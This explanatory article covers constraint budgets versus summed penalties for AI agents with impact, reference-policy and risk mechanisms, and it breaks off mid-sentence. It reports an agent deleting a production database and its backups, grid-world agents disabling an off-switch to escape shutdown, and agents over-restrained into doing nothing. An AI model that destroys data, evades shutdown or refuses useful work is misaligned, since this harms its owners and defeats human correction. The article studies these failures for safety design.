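# Constraint budgets in place of summed penalties for agents with several cautious mechanisms

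## What cautious mechanisms, penalties and budgets are

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. A cautious mechanism is any part of its design that holds it back from some actions in order to reduce harm. Designers can build in several at once, but mechanisms that each seem sensible may together make the agent too cautious to be useful. One proposed remedy is to give each mechanism an explicit budget, a limit within which the agent may act freely, instead of a penalty on everything the agent does.

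An agent that maintains a company's software might read bug reports, edit code, run tests and change server settings, using credentials that would also let it delete a database. Its designers might give it an impact penalty, which lowers its score for the changes it makes to the company's systems. They might also penalize it for diverging from a reference policy, a trusted pattern of behaviour such as that of an earlier version of the agent that people have examined. They might also have it use a pessimistic estimate of risk, so that it treats an action as more dangerous than its best guess when it has little evidence about that action.

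Such agents have caused accidents. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane described how the coding agent Cursor deleted his company's production database in about nine seconds, according to Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026). MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reported that the same call to the hosting provider also deleted the backups, and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

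### Why a correctable agent might carry all three

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop and change it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the usual requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not prevent or cause the button press, ensures that any new agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise does its task. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also asked that the agent not deceive people and that it tend to repair broken safety measures.

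An impact penalty serves this aim because a correction can come too late. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency* that designers often get the reward function wrong and fix it after watching the agent err, by which time the agent may have broken something irreplaceable. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Evading shutdown changes this a great deal, so the penalty also discourages the agent from escaping correction. In one of their small grid worlds, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled an off-switch. An ordinary learning agent disabled the switch and went on to its goal. The agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while a variant penalized only for *losses* of ability disabled it, because staying on did not reduce its abilities.

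The reference policy comes from ordinary language model training, where developers commonly penalize drift from a reference model to keep training stable. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is a reweighted copy of the reference, however long training runs. This lasting effect is attractive for a correctable agent because people have some evidence of how the reference behaves when they interrupt it, and that evidence carries over better to an agent that stays close to it.

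Pessimism about risk applies where evidence is missing. An agent that underestimates the chance of destroying data may destroy it before anyone can correct the estimate, whereas an overestimate usually causes some delay.

Each mechanism can also stop the agent from acting. Turner and colleagues scaled their penalty so that reaching the goal, worth 1, earned 1 − λ overall, where λ is the weight on impact. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. A pessimistic view of risk can have a similar effect. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard may appear, and a longer path whose fixed cost is within the safety threshold. It reports that a risk-averse agent could get stuck during learning and take neither path. That agent already had a limit on cost, so a limit alone does not guarantee that an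 agent will avoid excessive caution.

When all three penalties are added together in one objective, a repair can be worth more than any single penalty but less than their sum. The maintenance agent then leaves the bug unfixed. It may do the same with nearly every bug, because doing nothing has no measured impact, usually looks low-risk, and is close to the reference policy if that policy often defers to a human. Inaction can also do harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing likely ends in a crash. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a database is in a similar position.

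### The two formulas

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. The task objective J(π) is the expected total task reward when the agent follows π. A cost measure C<sub>i</sub>(π) is the number that mechanism *i* computes for the policy. For the maintenance agent, C₁ might be the amount of change relative to a baseline action, such as leaving the system alone. C₂ might be the KL divergence from the reference policy, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution departs from another. C₃ might be the estimated probability of a violation, such as unrecoverable data loss.

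The usual design subtracts all the costs from the objective:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \sum_i w_i\, C_i(\pi)$$

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the penalty weight, a fixed number that the designer chooses. The alternative sets a limit on each cost and leaves the task objective as it was:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

The number d<sub>i</sub> is the budget, the largest value of that cost measure the designer allows. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. Slack is the part of a budget the agent leaves unused, and a budget is binding if loosening it would raise task value.

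The designer has to supply a different kind of number for each formula. A weight is an exchange rate between a penalized quantity and task reward. Setting w₂ = 4 subtracts four points of task reward for each nat of divergence, and the designer learns only after training how many nats the agent ends up using. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that such a coefficient has no meaning on its own, since it only weighs one penalized quantity against the objective and the other penalized quantities, which may all be in different units. With several penalties, the designer has to choose the weights jointly. Even a single weight can take work to find. In an experiment they replicated, a neural network had to do without at least half its parameters, and the search for a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs. They cite earlier work in which a constrained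 method solved the same problem in one run.

A budget is expressed in the units of the thing it limits. An auditor can check a limit such as "at most a one in ten thousand chance of unrecoverable data loss", and a manager can dispute it. Raising that limit to one in a thousand is visibly a relaxation, but Ramirez and colleagues note that lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

Penalties and budgets also give the agent different incentives. Under a penalty, every unit of cost lowers the score, even when it comes from the small, harmless changes that any repair involves, but a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite cost. Under a budget, cost doesn't affect the score up to the limit and is forbidden beyond it, so the agent must turn down even a very valuable action that goes slightly over. Which one the designer wants depends on the kind of cost. Ramirez and colleagues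 argue for constraints only when requirements are not negotiable, and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

The standard formulation of a budget limits an average over many runs, so an agent that touched almost nothing on ninety-nine nights and rewrote half the system on the hundredth could satisfy it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes this objection for agents with spending limits, arguing that a bound on expected cost does not directly express whether individual requests stay within budget. A designer who cares about single bad nights can instead have the budget limit the probability that a run exceeds some threshold.

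### The constrained Markov decision process, and multipliers as prices

The budget form has a long history in control theory. A Markov decision process describes a sequence of decisions by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds further cost functions, each with a limit. In the usual version, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a policy's cost is the expected sum

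$$C_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the cost of one step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later steps. The classic treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its subject, in the description by its publisher Routledge, is a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses down and throughput up. An agent with three cautious mechanisms fits that description well, provided that each cost measure adds up over steps in this way.

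A Lagrange multiplier connects the budget form to the penalty form. It is a weight λ<sub>i</sub> on constraint *i*, and it turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(C_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

If a policy exceeds a budget, the inner minimization can lower its score without limit by raising λ<sub>i</sub>, so the policy cannot be optimal. If the policy stays under the budget, the minimizing λ<sub>i</sub> is zero and the cost drops out of the score.

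At the solution, the multiplier is the task value that the agent would gain from one more unit of budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a factory that earns profit and emits carbon dioxide. Without a limit, the learning algorithm emitted about 99 units against a budget of 31.35. The exact multiplier for the carbon constraint was 1.20, meaning that permission to emit one more unit would have added about 1.20 to profit. An algorithm that adjusted the multiplier as it learned settled at about 1.40. A multiplier of zero means that a little more budget would gain the agent nothing.

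A penalty weight can be seen as fixing in advance how much reward an agent should give up to reduce the penalized quantity by one unit. Lindner and colleagues read the weight on an impact penalty as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems (roughly, those where every local optimum is also a global one), the right weights make the constrained solution one of the best solutions of the penalized problem. This does not make the two forms interchangeable, because the penalized problem may have other best solutions that violate the constraint.

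Budgets and summed penalties are not quite equivalent. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a counterexample with two states, left and right. From the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the task but −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right stays there and earns +1 on both. Only one step counts. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy under the post's formulas is random. It moves from the left one time in three and gets a task value of 0.5. Never moving satisfies the constraint but gets only 0.25, and always moving breaks the constraint.

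The correct penalty weight here is 1. At that weight, the penalty for moving exactly cancels the gain, so every policy gets the same score and the score doesn't identify the right one. The agent always moves if the weight is slightly below 1 and never moves if it is slightly above.

In non-convex problems, the constrained solution may not even be among the tied solutions. Ramirez and colleagues show this by minimizing cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, with sin *x* no larger than some ε below 1. The solution is where sin *x* equals ε. With a fixed penalty on sin *x* instead, the minimum is always at one end of the interval, whatever the weight. It is either at π/2, which ignores the constraint, or at 0, which is far more cautious than the constraint requires.

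### Where the two forms came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested both a penalty and a budget for an agent's impact on its environment. They imagined a robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way of the box the robot has to move. Since nobody can list every object like the vase in advance, they suggested an impact regularizer, a general penalty on change to the environment. It was meant to make the agent prefer ways of reaching its goal with few side effects, or else "to give the agent a limited 'budget' of impact". They then discussed the difficulty of measuring change, but did not work out how the budget would differ from the penalty.

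Armstrong and Levinstein stated the penalty form algebraically in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), which later authors usually cite as a 2017 paper. They wrote the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures impact relative to a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ is the penalty weight. They kept u bounded and let R grow without bound, so that no task reward could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

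Armstrong and Levinstein also saw that the penalty weight μ is hard to set safely. A designer would naturally start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but a million reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. The two toy problems above have this kind of jump. Armstrong and Levinstein added that there may be no safe range if every useful action has some large predictable effect.

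Later research on impact mostly kept subtracting a penalty from the reward. Lindner and colleagues fit most proposals in the literature into one formula, the specified reward minus a weight times a deviation from a baseline, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates Turner and colleagues' version in the same form. Much of the effort went into deciding what R should measure. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide that problem into choosing a default world for comparison, deciding which differences matter, and predicting them, and they find difficulties in all three. These difficulties remain with a budget, because it limits the same quantity that the penalty weights and subtracts. Work on reference policies has moved further towards limits. For example, *ARES* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, treats its KL penalty as mathematically equivalent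 to a budget on deviation from the reference.

Whether budgets are worth using for an agent with several mechanisms depends on two things. The first is whether budgets prevent compounding, the extra caution that appears when mechanisms that were each set sensibly alone act together. The second is what it takes to divide the permitted caution and risk among the mechanisms, since someone has to choose every d<sub>i</sub>.

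No published experiment appears to have compared summed penalties with budgets in one agent that has impact, divergence and risk mechanisms together. The nearest case is *PulmoWorld* (2026), a medical model of how pneumonia develops over time. It trains its policy on an objective that contains both a KL term and a penalty for exceeding a risk budget, then enforces the same budget again when the policy selects an action. It combines a penalty with a budget but does not test one against the other across all three mechanisms. For now, the argument has to rest on the mathematics and on experiments with fewer mechanisms.

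## Why summed penalties compound and separate budgets need not

Summed penalties compound when several mechanisms penalize an agent for the same thing. For example, suppose the maintenance agent must choose an effort x for a repair, meaning how much of the system it changes, and the task value is 20x − x². The early changes fix most of the bug, later ones add less, and changes past x = 10 do harm. With no cautious mechanism, the agent picks x = 10 and gets a value of 100.

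The designer then adds an impact penalty of 6 per unit of effort. At effort x, additional effort adds task value at the rate 20 − 2x, so the agent stops when that rate falls to 6, at x = 7. This looks like a fair trade, since the agent touches 30% less of the system and task value falls only 9%, to 91.

Two colleagues do the same with their own mechanisms. One penalizes divergence from the reference policy and the other penalizes estimated risk, and in this task both measures happen to rise one for one with effort. Each colleague tests a weight of 6 alone, sees x = 7, and is satisfied. When all three penalties go into one objective, the total penalty is 18 per unit of effort, so the agent stops where 20 − 2x = 18, at x = 1, with a task value of 19. A fourth mechanism of the same kind raises the penalty to 24 per unit, which is more than even the first bit of effort adds to the task value,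 so the agent does nothing.

Each designer could instead turn the result of the solo test into a budget, x ≤ 7. The agent then picks x = 7 no matter how many of these budgets there are.

| Mechanisms measuring effort | Effort, weight 6 each | Task value | Effort, budget 7 each | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 7 | 91 | 7 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 7 | 91 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 | 7 | 91 |
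| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 91 |

Each of the first three penalties removes the same 3 units of effort, but the total lost value grows with the square of the number of penalties, from 9 with one to 36 with two and 81 with three. This happens because the agent gives up its least useful changes first, so each further cut removes something more valuable. Three mechanisms that would each reduce value by 9 on their own therefore reduce it by 81 together, rather than by 27.

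Three alarms are better evidence of danger than one, but their agreement does not make the harm three times as large. If a weight of 6 already reflects the full harm of a unit of change, summing three penalties with that weight counts the same harm three times.

### Complementary slackness

The budgets in the table don't compound because a new budget can only remove policies from the agent's options. If the agent's best policy already satisfies the new budget, that policy is still available and still the best, whatever the shape of the problem. A new penalty can change which policy scores highest, because it lowers the scores of policies by different amounts, including policies that every designer would accept. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) describe this difference in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*: "we aim to *satisfy* the constraints, not to *optimize*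 them."

The same result follows from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and these also show what happens to the multipliers. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list four of them. For three budgets d₁, d₂ and d₃ on effort, and an agent that does at least some work, they become:

$$x \le d_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(d_i - x) = 0, \qquad 20 - 2x = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3$$

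The agent stays within every budget, and no multiplier is negative. The last condition is the stopping rule from before, with multipliers in place of penalty weights. The condition λ<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub> − x) = 0, called complementary slackness, requires that either the budget has no slack or its multiplier is zero.

The proof takes one line. In a convex problem where some policy keeps strictly inside every budget, strong duality holds: with the right multipliers, the highest score in the Lagrangian form equals the task value of the best feasible choice x*. Therefore

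$$J(x^*) = \max_x \Big[J(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i (d_i - x)\Big] \;\ge\; J(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i (d_i - x^*) \;\ge\; J(x^*)$$

The two ends are equal, so the sum in the middle must be zero. None of its terms can be negative, because x* is feasible and the multipliers are at least zero, so every term is zero.

Suppose the three designers choose budgets of 7, 8 and 9. If the agent stopped short of 7, all three budgets would have slack, their multipliers would be zero, and the stopping rule would give x = 10, a contradiction. The agent therefore stops at x = 7, where only the budget of 7 binds. Its multiplier is 20 − 14 = 6, and the other two multipliers are zero. If its designer drops the budget of 7, effort rises to 8 and the multiplier on the budget of 8 rises from zero to 4.

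Unlike a fixed weight, a multiplier readjusts in this way whenever someone adds or removes a mechanism. The multiplier of 6 equals the weight the first designer chose for the impact penalty. That weight was right when the agent had one mechanism but became wrong when the colleagues added theirs.

The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain that economists call multipliers shadow prices. By Boyd and Vandenberghe's sensitivity result, a multiplier equals the rate of gain from loosening its budget only where the best achievable value changes smoothly with that budget. This can fail when budgets coincide. With three budgets of exactly 7, the optimality conditions fix only the sum of the multipliers, at 6, so the split could be 6, 0 and 0, or 2 each. Even if each multiplier is 2, loosening one budget by a unit gains nothing, because the other two still hold the agent at 7.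 Tightening one budget to 6 lowers the best achievable value by 7.

When an agent acts over many steps, its objective is generally not convex in the parameters of its policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that strong duality still holds for costs that accumulate over time, and complementary slackness follows.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested budgets closely related to those of 7, 8 and 9. In a simulated robot task, they gave each of six budgets two looser copies, so that a limit of 15 degrees, for example, was joined by limits of 20 and 25 degrees. Their method preserved the reward with all eighteen budgets in place, and only a few were active. For each policy update, the method drops any budget with more slack than the update could use up. They prove that this does not change which updates are allowed.

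The result about separate budgets describes the solution of the constrained problem, and a training algorithm can stop short of that solution. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to follow a circular path under limits on crossing the boundary and on high speed, which overlap because a fast robot tends to overshoot. They argue that overlapping limits do no harm in principle, but that an agent still learning overestimates what safety requires. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, a drone earned an average reward of 230 while using 84% of its tightest budget. Filtering out redundant constraint gradients raised these figures to 367 and 92%. For a rolling ball the gap in reward was small, 238 against 250, and both versions slightly exceeded the limit.

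### Partial overlap

In practice, cautious mechanisms rarely measure exactly the same thing. When the maintenance agent deletes an unfamiliar table, it changes the system a lot, departs from the reference policy and takes a poorly understood risk, so all three measures go up. When it applies a large but routine update, the impact measure goes up, but the other two may barely change.

In a simple example, an agent chooses effort x on the database and effort y on the code, with task value 20x − x² + 20y − y². One mechanism measures only changes to the database, x. Another measures all changes, x + y. If each has a weight of 6, the summed penalty is 12 per unit of x and 6 per unit of y. The agent then picks x = 4 and y = 7, for a task value of 64 + 91 = 155.

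Testing each mechanism alone gives the equivalent budgets. The database penalty alone gives x = 7, so its budget is 7. The penalty on all changes alone gives x = y = 7, so its budget is 14. Under both budgets the agent picks x = y = 7, for a value of 182. Under the summed penalties the value is 27 points lower, and the whole difference comes from database work, which both measures count.

The stopping rules here are 20 − 2x = λ₁ + λ₂ for the database and 20 − 2y = λ₂ for the code. At x = y = 7 they give λ₂ = 6 and λ₁ = 0. The agent has used exactly its database budget, but loosening that budget wouldn't help because the agent has no reason to shift effort from code to database. So although any budget with slack has a multiplier of zero, a fully used budget can have one too.

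Lim and Yoo give a general formula for the effect. Each cost measure has a gradient g<sub>i</sub>, the direction in which changing the policy raises that cost fastest. The combined push of the weighted penalties has a squared length of

$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \|g_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The second sum contains the interactions. In the two-effort example, the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the squared length is 36 + 72 + 72 = 180, where the last 72 comes from the overlap. For the three identical penalties on effort, interactions make up two thirds of the total, 216 out of 324.

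Penalties can also weaken each other. Lim and Yoo point out that two cost functions with opposing gradients partly cancel, so their combined push is weak even when the agent is violating both limits. Suppose the maintenance agent has one penalty on change and another on leaving a database migration half finished. Midway through a migration, the first discourages the changes that the second encourages, and their sum may restrain the agent less than either designer expected. Summed penalties can therefore make an agent too bold as well as too timid, depending on how the measures relate.

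If one mechanism measures only x and the other only y, they do not overlap, and neither summed penalties nor separate budgets compound. Penalty weights of 6 each give x = y = 7 and a value of 182, and so do budgets of 7 each. Either way the loss is 18, the sum of the two solo losses of 9.

This last result also depends on the task. In the example, the database work and the code work contribute to task value independently. If the agent could instead fix the bug in either place, only the total amount of work would matter, and task value would be 20(x + y) − (x + y)². A budget of 2 on either database changes or code changes alone would then leave the value at 100, because the agent could do the rest of the work in the other place. With both budgets, the agent could do only 4 units of work, and the value would drop to 64. This happens even though the measures have nothing in common, because each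 budget limits the work that could make up for the other. Penalties have the same effect more gradually. Budgets therefore remove the compounding that comes from overlap, but a designer still has to check whether they jointly block every good way of doing the task.

### Retuning the weights together

Compounding comes from setting each weight as though the other mechanisms didn't exist, so a designer who prefers penalties can remove it by setting the weights jointly. If the three penalties on effort have weights of 2 each, the weights sum to 6 and the agent picks x = 7. In the two-effort example, weights of 0 and 6 give x = y = 7 and recover the full 182.

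In convex problems, there are in principle always penalty weights that make the constrained solution optimal for the penalized problem. The proof by Ramirez and colleagues uses the multipliers of the constrained solution as the weights. The two problems then have the same stopping rule, so the constrained solution satisfies the rule for the penalized problem. Because the problem is convex, any point that satisfies this rule is a global optimum.

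The proof also shows that the designer needs the multipliers to know the weights, and finding the multipliers requires solving the constrained problem. Otherwise the designer has to search, and seven candidate values for each of three weights already make 343 combinations. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* notes that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost the trained policy incurs, and that tuning weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

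Jointly tuned weights are also correct only for one set of mechanisms. With weights of 2 each, switching off one mechanism raises effort to 8, and switching off two raises it to 9, because each weight is too small to keep effort at 7 alone. This matters if a cost measure can fail, for example because the agent's logs are missing. With three budgets of 7, effort stays at 7 as long as any one of them works.

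These weights are also correct for only one task. Suppose the next repair has a higher task value, 40x − x². Weights that add up to 6 let the agent go to x = 17, while a budget of 7 holds it at 7 and the multiplier rises to 26. For a less valuable repair, 12x − x², the weights cut effort to 3, for a value of 27. Under the budget, the agent picks its natural optimum of 6, for a value of 36, and the multiplier is zero. The weights may still be what the designer wants if a more valuable repair ought to justify more disruption. But a designer who meant to limit disruption to 7 would have to retune the weights for every task.

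Joint tuning is most reasonable when one team owns a stable set of mechanisms and the agent handles a narrow range of tasks. It works poorly when different teams own the mechanisms and add to them over time.

### Where no weights work

Outside convex problems there may be no right weights to find. The cosine example in the introduction, with *x* between 0 and π/2 and sin *x* at most ε, is one such case. With a fixed weight c, the agent minimizes

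$$P_c(x) = \cos x + c \sin x$$

The second derivative of this function is −cos *x* − c sin *x*, which is negative everywhere in the interval below π/2. The curve therefore bends downwards throughout, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the minimum is at π/2 for any weight below 1 and at 0 for any weight above 1. At exactly 1, the two ends tie.

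The multiplier at the solution is ε/√(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75 and the solution has cos *x* = 0.8. Using 0.75 as the penalty weight makes the slope of P<sub>c</sub> zero at the solution, but the solution is then at the top of the arch, where the penalized objective is worst in the whole interval. For ε = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.33, and using it as a weight sends the agent to 0.

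Ramirez and colleagues then solved the constrained problem correctly for eight values of ε between 0.1 and 0.8. They needed a damped rule for updating the multiplier, because with the plain rule the search either oscillated or got stuck at one end.

Something like the arch appeared when Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained an image-recognition network while penalizing the number of parameters it kept active. The network kept more than 80% of them as the penalty weight rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%. A designer who wanted 60% could not have reached it by adjusting the weight, whereas the constrained version came close to whatever target the researchers set. This is the same jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared for impact penalties, though here it was harmless.

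The sparsity experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated from that work was easier because intermediate levels of sparsity did exist. The search for a penalty weight was to end once the share of active parameters in a small digit-recognition network came within one percentage point of 50%. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs, each splitting the remaining range, gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. The search ended with that last result, slightly over the 50% limit.

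Ramirez and colleagues also say that overshooting the target hurts performance, but their figures hardly support this. Training accuracy was 99.97% at the sparsest setting and 99.99% at the final one. The experiment is good evidence of how much work tuning takes, but it only weakly supports claims about lost task value.

Their other experiment shows more of a loss. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried nineteen penalty weights between 0.0001 and 100. Eighteen gave either roughly 50%, as if there were no requirement, or close to 90% and above, where accuracy fell to about half. Only a weight of 2.15 gave a value in between, 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. With an adjustable multiplier, the designer chooses a step size for the adjustment instead of a weight. They tried twenty step sizes, including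 zero, and fifteen hit the 70% target with an accuracy of 84%. The multiplier nearly always settled at 1.83. A fixed weight near 1.83 might have worked as well, but it fell between two of the weights they tried.

The multipliers added little computation. Median training time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the classifier and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the sparse network. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. For the sparse network, seven penalized runs take about 57 minutes, while one constrained run takes a little over 8. These are small models with one constraint each, though, and constraints that require an agent to act in an environment take more computation to measure.

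Agents that act over many steps may also need to randomize, as in the two-state example in the introduction, where no fixed weight could single out the right policy. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that freezing the best multipliers as weights would solve such problems. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so training on the frozen sum gives the agent no reason to randomize in the right proportions. The exception is a budget so extreme that one reward dominates everything else.

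In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example where no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. They conclude that both penalties and classical methods for adjusting multipliers fail there. They instead let the agent's actions depend on the current multipliers as well as on the state of the environment. The case against fixed weights is therefore strong in such problems, but setting budgets doesn't by itself produce an agent that meets them with the least loss of reward.

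### A test for compounding

A designer with a working agent can test for compounding by removing mechanisms. The designer trains the agent with all of them, then with each one removed, then with each pair removed, and finally with none, and records the task value each time without subtracting any penalties. For two mechanisms A and B, the useful number is

$$\text{excess} = \text{gain without A} + \text{gain without B} - \text{gain without both}$$

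A gain here is the rise in task value compared with the full agent. If A and B act independently, the gains add up and the excess is zero. If they compound, removing either one recovers much of the value that they cost together, so the separate gains add up to more than the joint gain. The examples above give these results:

| Case | Gain without A | Gain without B | Gain without both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
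| Two of three identical penalties | 45 | 45 | 72 | 18 |
| Partial overlap, penalties | 27 | 36 | 45 | 18 |
| Partial overlap, budgets | 0 | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| No overlap, penalties or budgets | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Two ways to fix the bug, a budget on each | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Removing one mechanism at a time can give a misleading measure of the loss it causes. With the three identical penalties, each one seems to cause a loss of 45, although it would cause a loss of only 9 as the sole mechanism. A designer might conclude that each is badly calibrated and discard all three. With budgets, single removals can instead understate the loss. In the partial-overlap case, the database budget seems to cause no loss because the other budget is enough to cause the same loss without it, which explains the negative excess. With three identical budgets of 7, removing any one or two changes nothing, and the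 loss of 9 appears only in comparison with the run with no mechanisms.

The full test takes eight training runs for three mechanisms and 23 for six. The designer has to retrain the agent each time because habits learned under a penalty persist after it is removed. Training results also vary by chance, so each setting needs several repetitions to distinguish an excess of a few points from chance variation. Because the test switches off safety mechanisms, it belongs in a simulation or on a copy of the system.

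A positive excess shows that mechanisms compound, but not why. Overlap need not be the cause, since the last row of the table has the largest excess and no overlap. To find the cause, the designer can compute every cost measure for the same varied set of policies and check how strongly the measures correlate. If the correlation is high, the measures probably count the same harm several times, and the designer can merge them, retune their weights together or replace them with budgets. If it is low, the mechanisms are more likely blocking alternative ways to do the task, and replacing penalties with budgets will not help much.

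Yao and colleagues run a version of this check during training. They compare the gradients of two costs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the costs push the policy in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. If the cosine is above a chosen threshold, they call the constraints redundant. This result applies only to the current policy and can change as the agent learns. Lim and Yoo object that angles between raw parameters can mislead, so their measure of the angle accounts for how much a change in parameters alters the agent's action probabilities.

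Comparing measures in pairs can also miss an overlap. Lim and Yoo warn that one gradient can be nearly a combination of several others without being close to any one of them. If an agent has separate penalties on x, y and x + y, the cosine between the total and each part is only about 0.7, yet the total adds no information beyond the other two. A designer can catch this by predicting each measure from all the others together. If the prediction is good, the measure is redundant, but that alone is no reason to remove it. Three identical budgets cause no compounding, and if one fails, the other two still keep the agent within its limit.

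## Whether to budget impact or charge for it

Overlap between mechanisms is a reason to replace penalties with budgets, but some quantities suit a penalty better. Ramirez and colleagues reserve budgets for requirements, which must stay on one side of a meaningful threshold, and use penalties for preferences, which the designer would give up for enough task value. They also see a case for penalizing proxy quantities with no clear threshold, because a hard limit may separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem justifies.

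Limiting the chance of unrecoverable data loss is a requirement by this test. A company can name the chance it will tolerate and would turn down a faster repair that exceeded it. Impact looks more like a proxy. Nobody minds changed files as such, and most people would accept more disruption for a more important repair. Of the three mechanisms, impact therefore has the strongest case for a penalty. But the maintenance agent's owner may treat impact as both a proxy and a requirement, preferring that the agent edit three files rather than thirty while insisting that it never rebuild the whole system overnight.

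### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, the method Turner and colleagues introduced, measures impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals besides the task. For each goal *i*, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on that goal, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues the goal. The penalty compares this with the baseline action ∅, doing nothing:

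$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The division makes the result independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the maintenance agent has three auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves it able to earn 10, 8 and 2 on them. After it deletes an old table, it could earn 10, 3 and 3. The penalty is 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, or 0.3 after dividing by 20. At the paper's default of λ = 0.67, the deletion reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2. The small gain on the third goal also counts as impact because, as noted earlier, an agent that escapes shutdown gains abilities.

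The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and as few as five discouraged side effects in their grid worlds.

The baseline is harder to choose. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world where the agent never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call stepwise inaction. Doing nothing then always has zero penalty, and each action's effects count only once.

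Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. In the grid world with the off-switch, suppose the agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step measures as a small change, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the second step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the measured change is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The version of the agent that used this one-step comparison disabled the switch. The versions that left it alone simulated several further steps of inaction before comparing.

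### A search radius or an exchange rate

Alexander Turner, the first author of that paper, later compared budgets and penalties on impact directly. Let u(a) be the utility of a plan, I(a) its impact and R a positive number that the designer sets. Turner's two agents choose as follows:

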